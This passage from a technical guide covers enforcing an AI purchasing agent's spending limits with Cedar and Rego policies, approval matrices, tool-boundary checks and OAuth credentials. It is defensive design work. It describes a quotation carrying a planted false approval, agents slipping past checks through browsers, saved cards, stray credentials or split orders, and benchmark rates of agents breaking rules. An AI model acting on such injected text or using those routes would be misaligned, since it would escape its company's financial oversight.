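| £3,000 order under a signed contract, which is under both £25,000 and £5,000 | Let the budget holder approve it | Accept either office, use whichever row comes first, or return an error |
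| £50,000 order without a contract, which falls in two bands | Get both signatures, to be safe | Possibly accept one signature |
| £120,000 order without a contract, for "CEO / HOF and Board Approval" | Ask how the company did it last time | Apply the programmer's reading |
| Redundancy payment, which has no approver | Ask the CEO | Deny it with nobody to escalate to, or allow it with no approval |

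There are two plausible ways to fill the gap that the £40,000 order falls into. In the two highest bands, a signed contract lowers the approval needed by one step. The same pattern would give the missing band to directors, and "Under £25,000" may be a mistake for "Under £50,000". A more cautious repair would require the CEO or the Head of Finance, as for orders without a contract. The Head of Finance could approve the order under either repair, so a sensible employee would go there. But Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), denies any request that no rule permits. If the table were encoded as written, nobody could approve a £40,000 order, although the CEO alone could approve one for £60,000.

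When rows overlap, the result depends on how the programmer wrote the rules. If each row becomes a separate permission, an order needs to satisfy only one of them. An order for exactly £50,000 would then need one signature, because the "CEO or HOF" row permits it, even though a stricter row also applies. Prices are often round numbers, so this is bound to come up. If the rule has to name a single approving office, the £3,000 order produces two names. Open Policy Agent's *eval_conflict_error* page explains that evaluation then fails with an error, and that such a rule may work for months or years before an input triggers the conflict.

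Writing bands that cannot overlap fixes both problems. The University of Waterloo uses the form "Over $50,000 up to and including $100,000". New West End Company's *Tender Process* (2020) clearly places a £50,000 purchase in the band from £50,000 "to less than £100,000", but the next band starts "Over £100,000", so a purchase at exactly £100,000 has no tender rule. The tender bands apply alongside the approval matrix, so for a £60,000 purchase the agent would need to have asked at least three suppliers and obtained two quotations, as well as having the necessary approvals.

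Some overlapping rows are intentional. Emily Carr University lists spending limits of "up to" $50,000, $100,000, $500,000 and $1 million. Each is an office's ceiling, so several offices may approve a $30,000 expense. But its table for expenditure contracts also uses "up to" for rows that require different preliminary reviews. The purchaser reviews contracts of up to $100,000, and executives review larger ones. A programmer who treated those rows as ceilings would not know which review a $30,000 contract needs. Before encoding a row, the company has to decide whether it describes a band of amounts or an office's ceiling.

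The slash in "CEO / HOF and Board Approval" could mean that the board and both officers must approve, or the board and either officer. The next band down requires both officers, which favours the stricter reading. But New West End Company writes "CEO / HOF / People & Culture Manager" for bonuses, and it seems unlikely that all three must approve every bonus. Waterloo avoids the ambiguity by writing "One of the following", then "And", then a second list. For large insurance contracts, it requires two officers from a list, "at least one of whom must be" one marked with an asterisk. Software can check either kind of rule by counting the approvers from each group.

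The reading of a single clause can greatly change how many actions count as violations. Yu and colleagues found that 66.3% of the airline agent's state-changing calls broke the policy when the clause on obtaining the customer's confirmation was read strictly, compared with 36.8% when one confirmation could cover a batch of actions. A company faces the same choice when a director approves "ten laptops" and the agent places ten orders.

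The blank beside redundancy payments is the most dangerous defect, because a natural way to write the rule would allow those payments without any approval. Suppose the engine allows an action when every office on the approver list has agreed. If the list is empty, no office on it has failed to agree, so the condition is true and the payment goes through. The programmer should make an empty list an error. Emily Carr University covers such gaps by sending any contract that fits none of its categories to the President or the Vice-President, Finance + Administration. A rule like this lets an agent escalate a request it would otherwise have no way to complete.

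A less visible gap is the omission of senior offices. New West End's row for orders between £5,000 and £25,000 names directors, associate directors and the Head of Finance, but not the CEO. Everyone there probably assumes that the CEO may approve a £10,000 order, but an engine that checks the approver's office against the list would refuse. Royal Roads University's *Signing Authority* (2023) avoids this problem by stating that the President may approve any commitment in place of the usual officer. A company that wants higher offices to inherit the powers of lower ones should include a similar rule. It should also use one name per office, because software will treat "HOF" and "Head of Finance" as two different positions.

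Programmers should not settle these questions themselves. Royal Roads University refers questions of interpretation to its Vice-President, Finance and Operations, whose decision is final, and a company could have a similar office resolve the ambiguities in its table. The answers belong in the published matrix as well as in the code; otherwise employees and agents will soon follow different rules. Software can help find the questions. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (2016) presents algorithms that detect overlapping and missing rules in tables written in a standard notation.

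### What counts as the amount

A threshold is ambiguous unless the company defines the amount it applies to. New West End's matrix uses the annual amount for direct debits but doesn't define the value of a supplier contract. Suppose a supplier charges £22,000 a year, before value-added tax (VAT) at 20%, for a two-year service contract that the company may extend for two more years. The contract could fall into any of the four highest bands, depending on how the company calculates its value.

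| What the company counts | Without VAT | With VAT |
|---|---|---|
| One year | £22,000: a director, associate director or Head of Finance | £26,400: CEO or Head of Finance |
| The two-year term | £44,000: CEO or Head of Finance | £52,800: CEO and Head of Finance |
| The term and the extension | £88,000: CEO and Head of Finance | £105,600: the board must also approve |

An employee who wanted to avoid board approval could enter a contract's annual value instead of its total without breaking any written rule. An agent that fills in the amount field could do the same, deliberately or not. The enforcement point should therefore calculate the total itself from the price, the term and the options.

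For public contracts, the UK Government's *Valuation of Contracts* guidance would give £105,600, because it requires an estimate of the maximum payable, including VAT and any options to extend or renew. The British rule left out VAT until 2021, so old and new thresholds may be defined differently. Counting the maximum sends some contracts to senior offices because of extensions that nobody uses. It still seems the best choice for an agent's limits, because the alternative is to forecast which options the company will take up. A private company that reclaims its VAT could reasonably leave the tax out, as long as it does so everywhere.

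Kwantlen Polytechnic University defines "total value" twice in the same document. The first includes taxes and potential extensions. The second, for purchase requests, mentions neither but adds maintenance and disposal. Most employees would treat these as the same idea, but software needs one formula. A machine that is expensive to scrap could fall in different bands under the two definitions.

Some contracts have no maximum value. A cloud computing service may charge by use, and a subscription may renew every year until someone cancels it. The company can insist on a cap, count a fixed number of renewals or send all such contracts to a person. It must make sure the software doesn't read a blank amount as zero.

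Changes to an existing contract need their own rule. Suppose managers may approve up to $10,000, directors up to $50,000, and the finance director anything above that, and someone wants to add $10,000 of work to a $45,000 contract.

- Judged alone, the $10,000 amendment is within a manager's limit.
- Mount Holyoke College's *Policy and Procedure Regarding Contract Approval, Signatory Authority and Spending Limits* has amendments approved and signed in the same way as the original contract, which here means by a director.
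- Judged by the new total of $55,000, it needs the finance director.

Kwantlen Polytechnic University bases approval of an amendment on the full contract value. This is the safest rule, because otherwise a series of small amendments could raise a contract's value without limit. Royal Roads University also lets an officer sign an amendment only if the new total is within the officer's limit, but the next sentence of its policy requires higher approval only when "the value of the amendment" exceeds that limit. If a $10,000 amendment takes a contract past a director's $50,000 limit, the director may not sign it, but the policy doesn't send it to anyone else. A person would see what the drafters meant, but a policy engine would need the second sentence rewritten.

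Approval limits also need a rule for foreign currencies. Emily Carr University states its limits in Canadian dollars and applies the same figures to US dollars. At a rate of 1.40, a director with a $50,000 limit could approve a US$48,000 purchase worth C$67,200. This is crude, but it is unambiguous and needs no exchange rate. Royal Roads converts other currencies to their "equivalent value", which is more accurate but leaves open which day's rate to use. A €46,000 contract is worth $49,680 at a rate of 1.08 and $50,600 at 1.10, so a director with a $50,000 limit could sign it at the first rate but not at the second. A company could use the finance department's rate on the day of the request until the request is closed, so that a change in the rate doesn't make an approval insufficient.

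The enforcement point should reject an amount such as "about $5k" before it reaches the policy engine. According to Open Policy Agent's *OPA Errors Guide*, a value of the wrong type, such as a number where a function expects text, may leave a result undefined instead of raising an error.

### Sorting the clauses by what they need

A matrix's conditions other than amounts fall into three kinds, according to the information needed to apply them. Software can decide a *request clause* from the proposed action alone. A *record clause* also needs data from a system of record, the database whose entries the company treats as official. A *judgment clause* depends on an assessment that no field or database contains.

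Family Business Magazine's *Approval Authorities Matrix*, a one-page sample for companies, mixes all three, as do the university policies.

| Clause | Kind | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Two signatures for every wire transfer (Family Business Magazine) | Request | The payment method in the tool call, with the signatures attached |
| At most $20,000 a year in charitable gifts by the CEO (Family Business Magazine) | Record | The accounting ledger |
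| Enough uncommitted money in the budget (Royal Roads University) | Record | The budget system |
| Legal review of larger or longer contracts "outside of the ordinary course of business" (Family Business Magazine) | Judgment | A lawyer |
| Board approval for "precedent-setting" purchases (Kwantlen Polytechnic University) | Judgment | The appropriate vice president, then the board |
| Special handling of a "Significant Contract", for example one that could harm the university's reputation (Emily Carr University) | Judgment | The President and the Vice-President, Finance + Administration |

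Request clauses are the easiest to encode. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a rule on AWS's platform for agents can use the details of the tool call and the access token, a credential sent with the request.

Record clauses are only as reliable as the records they use. NIST's *Attribute Considerations for Access Control Systems* (2019) stresses that access decisions depend on accurate, timely data and that organizations should define the allowable values. If the vendor list updates every Friday, an agent can keep ordering until Friday from a supplier the company suspended on Monday. Each record clause therefore needs a named database, an owner and a maximum age for the data.

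The source of a fact must never be the agent's own statement. Yu and colleagues accept facts only from the results of real tool calls and the user's messages, so an agent cannot create an approval by asserting that "the user has approved this transfer". Within a company, some facts need stronger evidence than the user's word. A manager's message is good evidence of what the manager wants, but proof of the board's approval should come from the system that records it.

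The company also has to decide what happens when a fact is missing. In the system that Yu and colleagues built, a missing fact blocks the action if the rule is a precondition but allows it if the rule is a prohibition. Cedar carries a similar risk because it ignores any rule that produces an error. Suppose a company permits orders in general and forbids orders from suspended vendors. If a vendor's status is missing and the prohibition produces an error, the order goes through. If the company instead permits orders only from vendors whose status is "approved", the same missing fact leads to a denial. Matrix conditions should take this second form wherever possible.

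The share of clauses that software can decide will vary from company to company. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, sorted the requirements in policies for three kinds of simulated agent. Fixed checks in program code could enforce 42 of 51 requirements for customer service, 17 of 18 for an in-car assistant and 34 of 57 for a medical records assistant, or 74% in all. Most needed only simple checks. None of these policies was a delegation matrix, and a language model generated the medical one. Code may be able to enforce a larger share of a matrix, since so much of it concerns amounts and offices. But this share is a poor measure of what is at stake, because a single clause about "significant" contracts may cover the largest deals a company makes.

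Companies can sometimes reword a clause that requires judgment so that software can check it. Hong and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A developer could block the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". The new rule is precise, but it misses requests worded differently and would frustrate a customer who asked for "my money back".

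The sample matrix from Family Business Magazine requires legal review of any contract with an indemnity clause (a promise to cover another party's losses) that exposes the company to additional liability. Recognizing such a clause takes legal skill. Kwantlen Polytechnic University exempts contracts from legal review if they are based on templates that its lawyers helped to develop. A company could adopt a stricter version of this exemption, in which the agent may use only unaltered templates from an approved list and must send every other contract to a lawyer. Software can check whether a template has been altered. The drawback is that lawyers will have to review some harmless contracts.

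Each remaining judgment clause should be marked for escalation to a named office that decides. But any contract might turn out to be "significant", so an engine that escalated whenever the clause could apply would escalate every contract. The office-holder can decide in advance that small orders from known vendors on standard terms are not significant, and let the agent handle those. Recognizing exceptions among these orders is a harder problem, which the matrix cannot solve.

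### An illustrative clean matrix and agent grant

An imaginary company that has finished this work might have the following rows for service contracts. The figures are illustrative.

| Total value | Who may approve and sign | Who must also agree |
|---|---|---|
| Up to and including $10,000 | A manager, a director or the finance director | Nobody |
| Over $10,000, up to and including $50,000 | A director or the finance director | Nobody |
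| Over $50,000, up to and including $250,000 | The finance director | The general counsel |
| Over $250,000 | The board, whose chair signs | Nobody |

Total value is the most the company could have to pay over the full term, including taxes, extensions and renewals. It is in US dollars, converted at the finance department's exchange rate on the day of the request. For an amendment, the total value is the contract's new total. A contract without a maximum has no total value, so the engine denies it until someone negotiates a cap. The table covers only service contracts, and the engine denies anything else.

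One of the directors has issued a grant to a purchasing agent.

| Term of the grant | Limit | Source of the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Service orders from approved vendors | Vendor list in the purchasing system |
| Each order | Total value of up to and including $5,000 | Calculated from the order's price, term and options |
| Each calendar month | Up to and including $20,000 across all the agent's orders, counted when it places them | Order records in the purchasing system |
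| Sub-delegation | None | The grant itself |
| End date | June 30, 2027 | The grant itself |

The director could approve ten times as much per order, but has set the agent's limit low enough that a mistake would be affordable. If the agent has ordered $13,000 of services so far in March, it can place a $4,800 translation order with an approved vendor. If it has ordered $16,000, the same order would bring the total to $20,800, so the order goes to the director. A one-year subscription at $4,800 with an option to renew for a second year has a total value of $9,600, so it goes to the director even if the agent has spent nothing that month.

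## Writing the matrix as policy code and placing the check outside the model

Once the table is clean, a programmer can turn it into rules for a policy engine. Role-based access control works for a small table but soon becomes hard to manage in a large company.

### From roles to attributes

Suppose a company's full matrix covers 6 offices, 12 categories of spending, 4 amount bands and 10 business units. If roles have to do all the work, each role must fix one of each, as in "director, IT services, $10,000 to $50,000, marketing". The number of possible roles is then:

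`6 × 12 × 4 × 10 = 2,880`

The company wouldn't need all of these roles, because managers have no authority in the top bands. But a marketing director who may approve the two lowest bands in every category would hold 24 roles, and would have to replace all 24 after moving to sales. Splitting one band in two could add as many as 720 more roles.

Attribute-based access control avoids this multiplication. The company stores 72 limits, one for each office in each category, and records everyone's business unit. One rule can then compare any order's total with the limit for the approver's office, and another can compare business units. If the board raises the directors' limit for services from $50,000 to $60,000, the company changes one figure and no rules.

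The data still includes offices, but as records that hold limits. Cedar's documentation advises against naming roles as the principals in rules, because a rule about a role cannot use facts about the person who holds that role, such as their job level.

### The facts behind the rules

The rules below encode the clean table for service contracts and the director's grant to the purchasing agent. They use Cedar, which, as Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues explain in *Cedar* (2024), supports roles and attributes in one language. A Cedar rule refers to a principal (who is asking), an action and a resource (what the action affects). Here the resource is the proposed order. A schema lists the facts that each one carries:

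```
entity Office { aloneCents: Long, jointCents: Long };
entity Person { office: Office };
entity Agent {
  office: Office,
  orderLimitCents: Long,
  grantEnds: datetime
};
entity Order {
  category: String,
  totalCents: Long,
  vendorStatus?: String,
  requester?: Person,
  approver?: Person,
  secondApprover?: Person
};
action execute, propose appliesTo {
  principal: [Agent], resource: [Order], context: { now: datetime }
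};
action approve appliesTo { principal: [Person], resource: [Order] };
```

A question mark means the fact may be missing. The agent's `office` is that of the director who issued the grant, and the requester is the employee who asked the agent for the service. Each office has two limits. `aloneCents` is the most it may approve by itself, and `jointCents` is the most it may approve if the general counsel agrees.

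| Office | `aloneCents` | `jointCents` |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 1000000 ($10,000) | 1000000 ($10,000) |
| Director | 5000000 ($50,000) | 5000000 ($50,000) |
| Finance director | 5000000 ($50,000) | 25000000 ($250,000) |
| General counsel | 0 | 0 |

The agent's `orderLimitCents` is 500000 ($5,000), and its grant ends at midnight on June 30, 2027. With twelve categories, each office would need two limits per category. Cedar's schema language supports storing these limits as tags, which a rule looks up by name.

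All amounts are in whole cents because Cedar's ordinary number type holds only whole numbers, which `<=` can compare directly. Cedar also has a decimal type with up to four decimal places, but it needs a separate comparison function, and comparing a decimal with a whole number produces an error. Whole cents also avoid floating-point rounding errors. In floating-point arithmetic, 1.10 + 2.20 comes out slightly above 3.30, so items that add up to exactly the limit could count as exceeding it.

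Confusing dollars with cents is more dangerous than rounding. If the purchasing system sends a $400,000 order as `400000`, the engine reads it as 400,000 cents, or $4,000, which is within the agent's limit. The enforcement point should convert the amount itself, and putting `Cents` in every field name makes mistakes easier to spot.

Cedar has no division, so a rule can handle a percentage limit by multiplying both sides of the comparison instead. For example, if a company lets an invoice exceed its order by up to 10%, the rule can check that ten times the invoice amount is no more than eleven times the order amount.

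Cedar's security guidance recommends identifiers that are never reused, such as long random strings. If the company retires an agent called `purchasing-agent` and later gives that name to a new one, the new agent inherits any grant still stored under the name.

### The rules in Cedar

This rule lets the agent place a small order by itself:

```
@id("agent-alone")
permit (principal, action == Action::"execute", resource)
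when {
  resource.totalCents > 0 &&
  resource.totalCents <= principal.orderLimitCents &&
  resource.totalCents <= principal.office.aloneCents
};
```

The total must be within both the grant's limit and the director's own limit. Checking that the total is above zero catches an order whose blank amount has turned into a zero. The rule leaves out the grant's monthly limit of $20,000 because checking that limit requires a running total of earlier orders.

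The grant also restricts the agent to services from approved vendors, and it expires:

```
@id("inside-grant")
forbid (
  principal,
  action in [Action::"execute", Action::"propose"],
  resource
)
unless {
  resource has vendorStatus &&
  resource.vendorStatus == "approved" &&
  resource.category == "services" &&
  context.now < principal.grantEnds
};
```

If the vendor status is missing, the `has` test makes the `unless` condition false, so the prohibition applies and Cedar denies the order. Without the test, a missing status would cause an error and Cedar would skip the prohibition. The schema requires the other facts in this rule, so the enforcement point should check every request against the schema before Cedar evaluates it.

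Larger orders need approval from an office with a high enough limit, and sometimes from the general counsel as well:

```
@id("approved-by-office")
permit (principal, action == Action::"execute", resource)
when {
  resource has approver &&
  resource.totalCents > 0 &&
  (
    resource.totalCents <= resource.approver.office.aloneCents ||
    (
      resource has secondApprover &&
      resource.secondApprover.office == Office::"general-counsel" &&
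      resource.totalCents <= resource.approver.office.jointCents
    )
  )
};
```

This one rule covers the three lower rows of the clean table. A director's approval is enough for a $40,000 contract. For a $62,000 contract, only the finance director's joint limit is high enough, and the general counsel must also have agreed.

People give approvals through a third action, `approve`. Any employee may record one, but the rule above ignores it if their office has too low a limit. Employees may not approve orders that they requested:

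```
@id("people-approve")
permit (principal is Person, action == Action::"approve", resource);

@id("no-self-approval")
forbid (principal, action == Action::"approve", resource)
unless {
  resource has requester &&
  resource.requester != principal
};
```

If the director asks the agent for a $9,600 subscription, another director, a manager or the finance director has to approve it. The agent can't approve anything, because the only rule that permits approval applies to people. Oracle's prototype for controlling agents is built on the same principle, that an agent never approves its own action.

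The last prohibition protects a reserved matter, in this case service contracts above $250,000:

```
@id("reserved-for-board")
forbid (principal, action == Action::"execute", resource)
when { resource.totalCents > 25000000 };
```

This is the only rule with an amount written into it. Someone in finance may need to update office limits every year, but they should not be able to change the board's threshold by editing a table.

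### Why denial is the default and prohibitions win

Cedar denies requests by default, so a programmer who forgets a row of the matrix only blocks some orders that the agent should be allowed to place, and employees will soon complain. If Cedar allowed requests by default, the same mistake would let unauthorized orders through, and the company might not notice until an audit.

Cedar denies a request if any `forbid` rule matches, however many `permit` rules also match. If someone added a zero to the finance director's joint limit, making it $2.5 million, the rule for approved orders would permit a $300,000 contract, but the reserved-matter rule would still block it. The company can therefore add permissions without checking each one against every prohibition. The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision. Cutler and colleagues modelled Cedar and proved its main design properties in Lean,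 software for checking mathematical proofs.

The drawback is that a careless prohibition can cancel a permission. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of an online retailer's agent. One rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, but another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers, so gold customers get no refunds. Any exception has to go in the prohibition's `unless` clause. If the board wants the agent to place one particular $300,000 order, someone has to amend the reserved-matter rule, because adding a permission would have no effect. Requiring that amendment seems reasonable for a reserved matter.

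### Getting three outcomes from two answers

A policy engine returns "allow" or "deny", but a matrix has three outcomes. The agent may act alone, it may act once someone else approves, or it may not act at all. A denial doesn't distinguish the last two. If the enforcement point escalated every denial, directors would receive requests they cannot or should not approve. If it escalated none, the agent could never place an order above $5,000.

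The schema solves this by treating "execute" and "propose for approval" as separate actions, each with its own permissions. The agent may propose any order with a positive total:

```
@id("propose")
permit (principal, action == Action::"propose", resource)
when { resource.totalCents > 0 };
```

The enforcement point first sends the engine a request for `execute`. If the engine denies it, the enforcement point sends a request for `propose`. The prohibition on acting outside the grant covers both actions, so the agent can't even propose an order from a suspended vendor.

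| `execute` | `propose` | What the enforcement point does |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Not needed | Places the order |
| Deny | Allow | Sends the order to an office that can approve it |
| Deny | Deny | Refuses and tells the agent why |

The agent makes the same tool call in every case and doesn't have to work out whether it needs approval. If it wrongly treats a $9,600 order as within its spending limit, the mistake does no harm because the order becomes a proposal.

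Four requests in March 2027 show how the rules work together.

| Request | `execute` | `propose` | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,800 translation, approved vendor, no approvals | Allow | Not needed | The agent places the order |
| $62,000 consultancy, approved vendor, finance director has approved | Deny | Allow | The order goes to the general counsel |
| $4,800 translation, suspended vendor | Deny | Deny | Refused |
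| $300,000 consultancy, approved vendor, finance director and general counsel have approved | Deny | Allow | The proposal goes to the board |

The engine denies the $62,000 order because it exceeds what the finance director may approve alone and no second approval is on file. Once the general counsel approves the order, the enforcement point resubmits the `execute` request and the engine allows it.

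The order from the suspended vendor satisfies the rule for small orders, but the prohibition overrides that rule. The director could reasonably object that this is inflexible if the suspended vendor is the only translator available. A person can still place the order outside the agent's grant or get the vendor reinstated first.

The board can approve the $300,000 contract, but the clean table requires the board's chair to sign it. The agent still can't place the order after the board approves it.

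### One rule in Rego

When the enforcement point escalates an order, it also needs to know which office to ask. Cedar does not return a list of suitable approvers. Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, can return lists and tables as well as yes or no. This rule lists every office that could approve an order alone:

```
package matrix

can_approve contains office if {
  some office, limits in data.offices
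  input.order.total_cents > 0
  input.order.total_cents <= limits.alone_cents
}
```

For a $9,600 subscription, the rule returns the manager, the director and the finance director. For the $62,000 consultancy, it returns an empty set, meaning that no office can approve the order alone. A programmer must not take this to mean that the order needs no approval. A second rule would have to list the offices that can approve it jointly.

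Rego can also count how many people on a list have approved, which suits rules such as Waterloo's requirement that two finance officers authorize a large payment. Cedar cannot count the members of a set, so the enforcement point would have to count the approvals and pass the number to the engine, which moves part of the rule out of the policy.

The extra power makes some mistakes easier. Rego does not deny by default, so the programmer has to write that rule, as Micro Focus' *Example of an OPA Policy Document* does with the line `default allow := false`. According to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, a comparison with an undefined value is also undefined, even when the comparison is "not equal". If a rule denies orders whose vendor status is not "approved", it will not deny an order whose vendor status is missing.

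Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines* reports that Rego fails 18 of 27 tests and Cedar fails 4. Teleport sells access-control software and funded the test suite, which is by the security firm Doyensec. Some of the results are predictions, and Teleport discourages using the tests to compare languages. A few of Rego's failures involve features that Cedar lacks, such as network calls. Both languages fail the test of whether prohibitions still hold when an error occurs. Cedar's failure on that test is a prediction, but it is consistent with how Cedar skips rules that produce errors.

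Cutler and colleagues, most of whom worked at AWS, found Cedar about 43 to 81 times faster than Rego on three sample applications. The difference in speed hardly matters for purchase orders, because people are used to waiting for them.

Cedar seems the better choice for the final check on a matrix whose rules mostly compare amounts, offices and statuses. It gives programmers fewer ways to make mistakes, and finance staff have a fair chance of understanding the rules. Rego is better when the policy has to count approvers or return a list of them, or when the company already uses Open Policy Agent and has people who know it well. A company could also use Cedar for the check and find the approvers with a few lines of ordinary code.

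### Rules in the prompt or at the tool boundary

A company could paste the matrix into the model's instructions instead of using a policy engine. The agent would read that orders above $5,000 need approval, and it would usually comply. This takes almost no effort and also covers clauses that need judgment, such as special treatment for "significant" contracts.

AWS argues against relying on instructions alone, because models do not reliably separate commands from data. A supplier's quotation might contain the sentence "the finance director has already approved this purchase", and the model might treat it as a real approval. AWS recommends treating the model as untrusted and checking its tool calls, because the model can affect the outside world only through those calls. AWS sells a gateway that checks them, but the argument applies to any company's gateway.

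A check at the tool boundary restricts what the agent can commit the company to, but leaves it free to choose suppliers and compare prices. The company could also reduce the risk by fixing every step of the agent's work in advance, but then it would have little need for an agent. It could have a person approve every order, but people who approve hundreds of routine requests stop reading them carefully.

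The agent's identity and limits come from the company's records, but the vendor and price come from the model's tool call and may be wrong or made up. The agent can't get around its limit with a made-up price if the purchasing system sends the supplier the same price that the engine checked. If the agent invents a price of $4,000 for a $9,000 service, the supplier receives an offer of $4,000 and will probably refuse it.

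The gateway can also hide tools that the rules would never let the agent use, as AWS's gateway does when the agent asks for a list of tools. An agent with a grant for services would never see the tool that releases payments. The agent might still try to buy equipment through the order tool, so the gateway still has to check each call.

### What an external check adds

Hong and colleagues compared written instructions with enforcement in code. Every version of their agents had the full policy in its instructions, and some also had guardrails, which are checks in ordinary program code that reject tool calls that break a rule. Their most detailed test used MedAgentBench, a set of 300 simulated tasks such as looking up patient records and ordering medication.

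MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so the researchers used language models and an automated hazard analysis to write one with 88 requirements. They excluded 31 that the agent could not act on or that weren't really requirements. Of the remaining 57, they judged that code could enforce 34. The benchmark already enforced one of these, and ten needed medical knowledge the researchers lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug. They coded the other 23 by hand.

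GPT-5 then did the tasks with three sets of tools. The raw tools could send any read or write request to the records system. The typed tools were eight specific functions, each with its own defined inputs. The third set added the guardrails to those eight functions. The evaluation also included 50 adversarial tasks, written by a language model, in which a simulated user tried to make the agent break a rule.

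| Tools | Unsafe runs, original tasks | Unsafe runs, adversarial tasks | Tasks completed, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 39% | 78% | 64% |
| Typed | 23% | 62% | 59% |
| Typed, with guardrails | 0% | 0% | 67% |

To count violations without guardrails, the researchers ran the same checks but only recorded the actions the checks would have blocked. A run was unsafe if it broke at least one coded rule or if the agent couldn't supply a fact that a check needed. The second condition may somewhat overstate how often the agents were unsafe. But the researchers could not classify 9.7% of the original runs with raw tools, and some of those may also have been unsafe.

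The 0% violation rate covers only the 23 coded rules, and it follows from the design, because the guardrails reject every call that breaks one of those rules. An agent with guardrails could still have ordered a drug in the wrong unit. Similarly, the Cedar rules above stop a purchasing agent from placing a $6,000 order without approval, but they don't stop it from spending $4,800 on an unnecessary translation.

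The results without guardrails are more informative. GPT-5 was given the rules and no user was trying to trick it, but it still broke at least one rule or failed to supply a needed fact in 23% of runs with typed tools. With raw tools, this unsafe rate was 39%. A company should therefore switch to typed tools first, by giving its agent a tool that creates service orders instead of one that can send any request to the purchasing system.

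Other agents showed a similar pattern. In a simulated airline, GPT-4o was unsafe in 52% of runs and GPT-5 in 20%, with another 10% unclear. As a car's voice assistant, GPT-5 was unsafe in 21% of runs. Both models are well behind current ones, and the drop from 52% to 20% suggests that newer models would break fewer rules. But even a 1% rate would mean ten bad orders in every thousand, and one of them could be for $300,000.

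The agents completed more tasks with guardrails in every comparison, although the gain was statistically significant only for the car assistant and against the typed medical tools. Hong and colleagues suggest that a blocked agent learns from the error message and tries a permitted route. For a matrix, the message should state the remedy, such as "this order needs a director's approval". It may be better to leave out the exact limit, because stating it could encourage the agent to split the order to stay under it.

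Of the requirements that code could enforce across the three agents, 95% needed only basic methods, such as checking a tool's inputs or requiring a fixed confirmation step. Five requirements, all medical, needed software that follows the order of events or tracks where information goes. The Cedar rules for the matrix compare numbers and look up offices, so they need only basic methods.

### Conditions for the check to hold

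Correct rules don't help if the agent can place an order without being checked against them. AWS's policy applies only to calls that go through its gateway. An agent with a web browser might open a supplier's site and buy with a saved card. It might also commit the company to a purchase by email, upload a spreadsheet that the purchasing system turns into orders overnight, or ask another agent to buy. The company has to find all these routes and either close each one or put the same check on it.

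Zhou and Zhang describe systems that work below the agent's tools, for example by intercepting the browser's web requests or confining the programs that run the tools. These systems can catch actions that a check on tool calls would miss, but someone has to work out which web requests are purchases. Where the company controls the purchasing system, it is simpler to make that system refuse any agent's order that does not come from the enforcement point.

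The order must also stay the same between the check and the purchase. If the agent can edit the order after the engine has allowed it, a $4,800 order can become a $48,000 one. The enforcement point, rather than the agent, should therefore send the order exactly as the engine checked it.

The enforcement point must refuse the agent's action if the engine is unreachable, takes too long or receives a badly formed request. The sample application in AWS's *Using Open Source Cedar to Write and Enforce Custom Authorization Policies* follows this basic pattern and continues only after an explicit "allow". The enforcement point should also refuse when Cedar returns "allow" but reports an error in one of the rules, because the skipped rule might have been a prohibition. An engine outage therefore stops all the agent's orders, including harmless ones, but most companies should be able to live with this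 for a few hours because employees can still buy through the normal process.

A failure after the engine approves an order needs different treatment. If the purchasing system doesn't reply, the order may already exist, and retrying could buy the service twice. Giving each order a unique number lets the purchasing system reject the duplicate.

Finally, the agent must hold no other credentials that would let it buy or pay. A forgotten password in a configuration file or an employee's open session would let it bypass the check. Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which an intermediary keeps the credentials and uses them only for permitted requests. In the purchasing example, the enforcement point would hold the login to the purchasing system, and the agent could only submit requests. An engineer can test this by trying to place a $6,000 order without approval, using exactly the agent's access.

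## Carrying the limits in OAuth scopes and other credentials

The Cedar rules compare an order with facts about the agent and its grant, so the enforcement point needs reliable evidence of which agent sent the order and whose authority it is using. Software normally supplies this evidence in a credential sent with each request. A company could also write the grant's limits into the credential, so that any system receiving it could check them. This works well for some limits, but a credential's contents stay the same until it expires, even if the company changes the grant an hour after issuing the credential.

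### How OAuth gives a program limited access

OAuth is the usual standard for letting one program use another on a person's behalf without the person's password. *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview*, a review for the industry standards group Decentralized Identity Foundation, compares OAuth to a valet key, which lets an attendant park the car but not open the glovebox (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026).

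Suppose a director wants the purchasing agent to create orders in the company's purchasing system. In the most common version of OAuth, this takes five steps:

1. The agent's software sends a request to the purchasing system, which refuses it because it carries no access token.
2. The software finds the authorization server, which issues tokens for the purchasing system.
3. It opens that server's login page in the director's browser. The director signs in, sees what access the software wants and agrees.
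4. The authorization server returns a one-time code, and the software exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The software attaches the token to every request. The purchasing system checks that the token is genuine, still in date and meant for this system.

The agent never sees the director's password, and the token may expire within the hour. By default, though, anyone who obtains the token can use it. Zagidulin and Caballero consider such tokens dangerous for agents because they often end up in logs and in the text that a model reads. A safer variant requires the software to sign each request with a secret key, which makes a stolen token useless without the key. The enforcement point in the purchasing example already holds the login to the purchasing system, so it should hold the token and the key too.

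### What a scope leaves out

An OAuth scope is a label in the token that names a kind of access. A file service might define `files:read`, and a payment system `payments:write`. OAuth doesn't specify what these labels allow, so their meaning depends on the service.

The scope `payments:write` lets a program create payments but doesn't specify an amount, payee or purpose. The equivalent for the purchasing agent would be `orders:write`, which doesn't restrict the agent to services or approved vendors. It also has no field for the director's limits of $5,000 per order and $20,000 per month, or for the ban on sub-delegation. The token has an expiry time, but the authorization server could issue a new token after that, so it would need a separate rule to stop issuing them after June 30, 2027.

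A company might try to fix this with one scope per amount band, such as `orders:write:up-to-10000`. The company in the earlier example, with 12 categories of spending, 4 bands and 10 business units, would need up to 480 scopes. Even these wouldn't cover the director's grant, because $5,000 isn't the limit of any band in the matrix. Every grant with its own limit would need another scope. If the director later cut the limit to $4,000, the company would have to replace the tokens already in use or change the meaning of a scope while agents were relying on it.

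### A token with amounts and names in it

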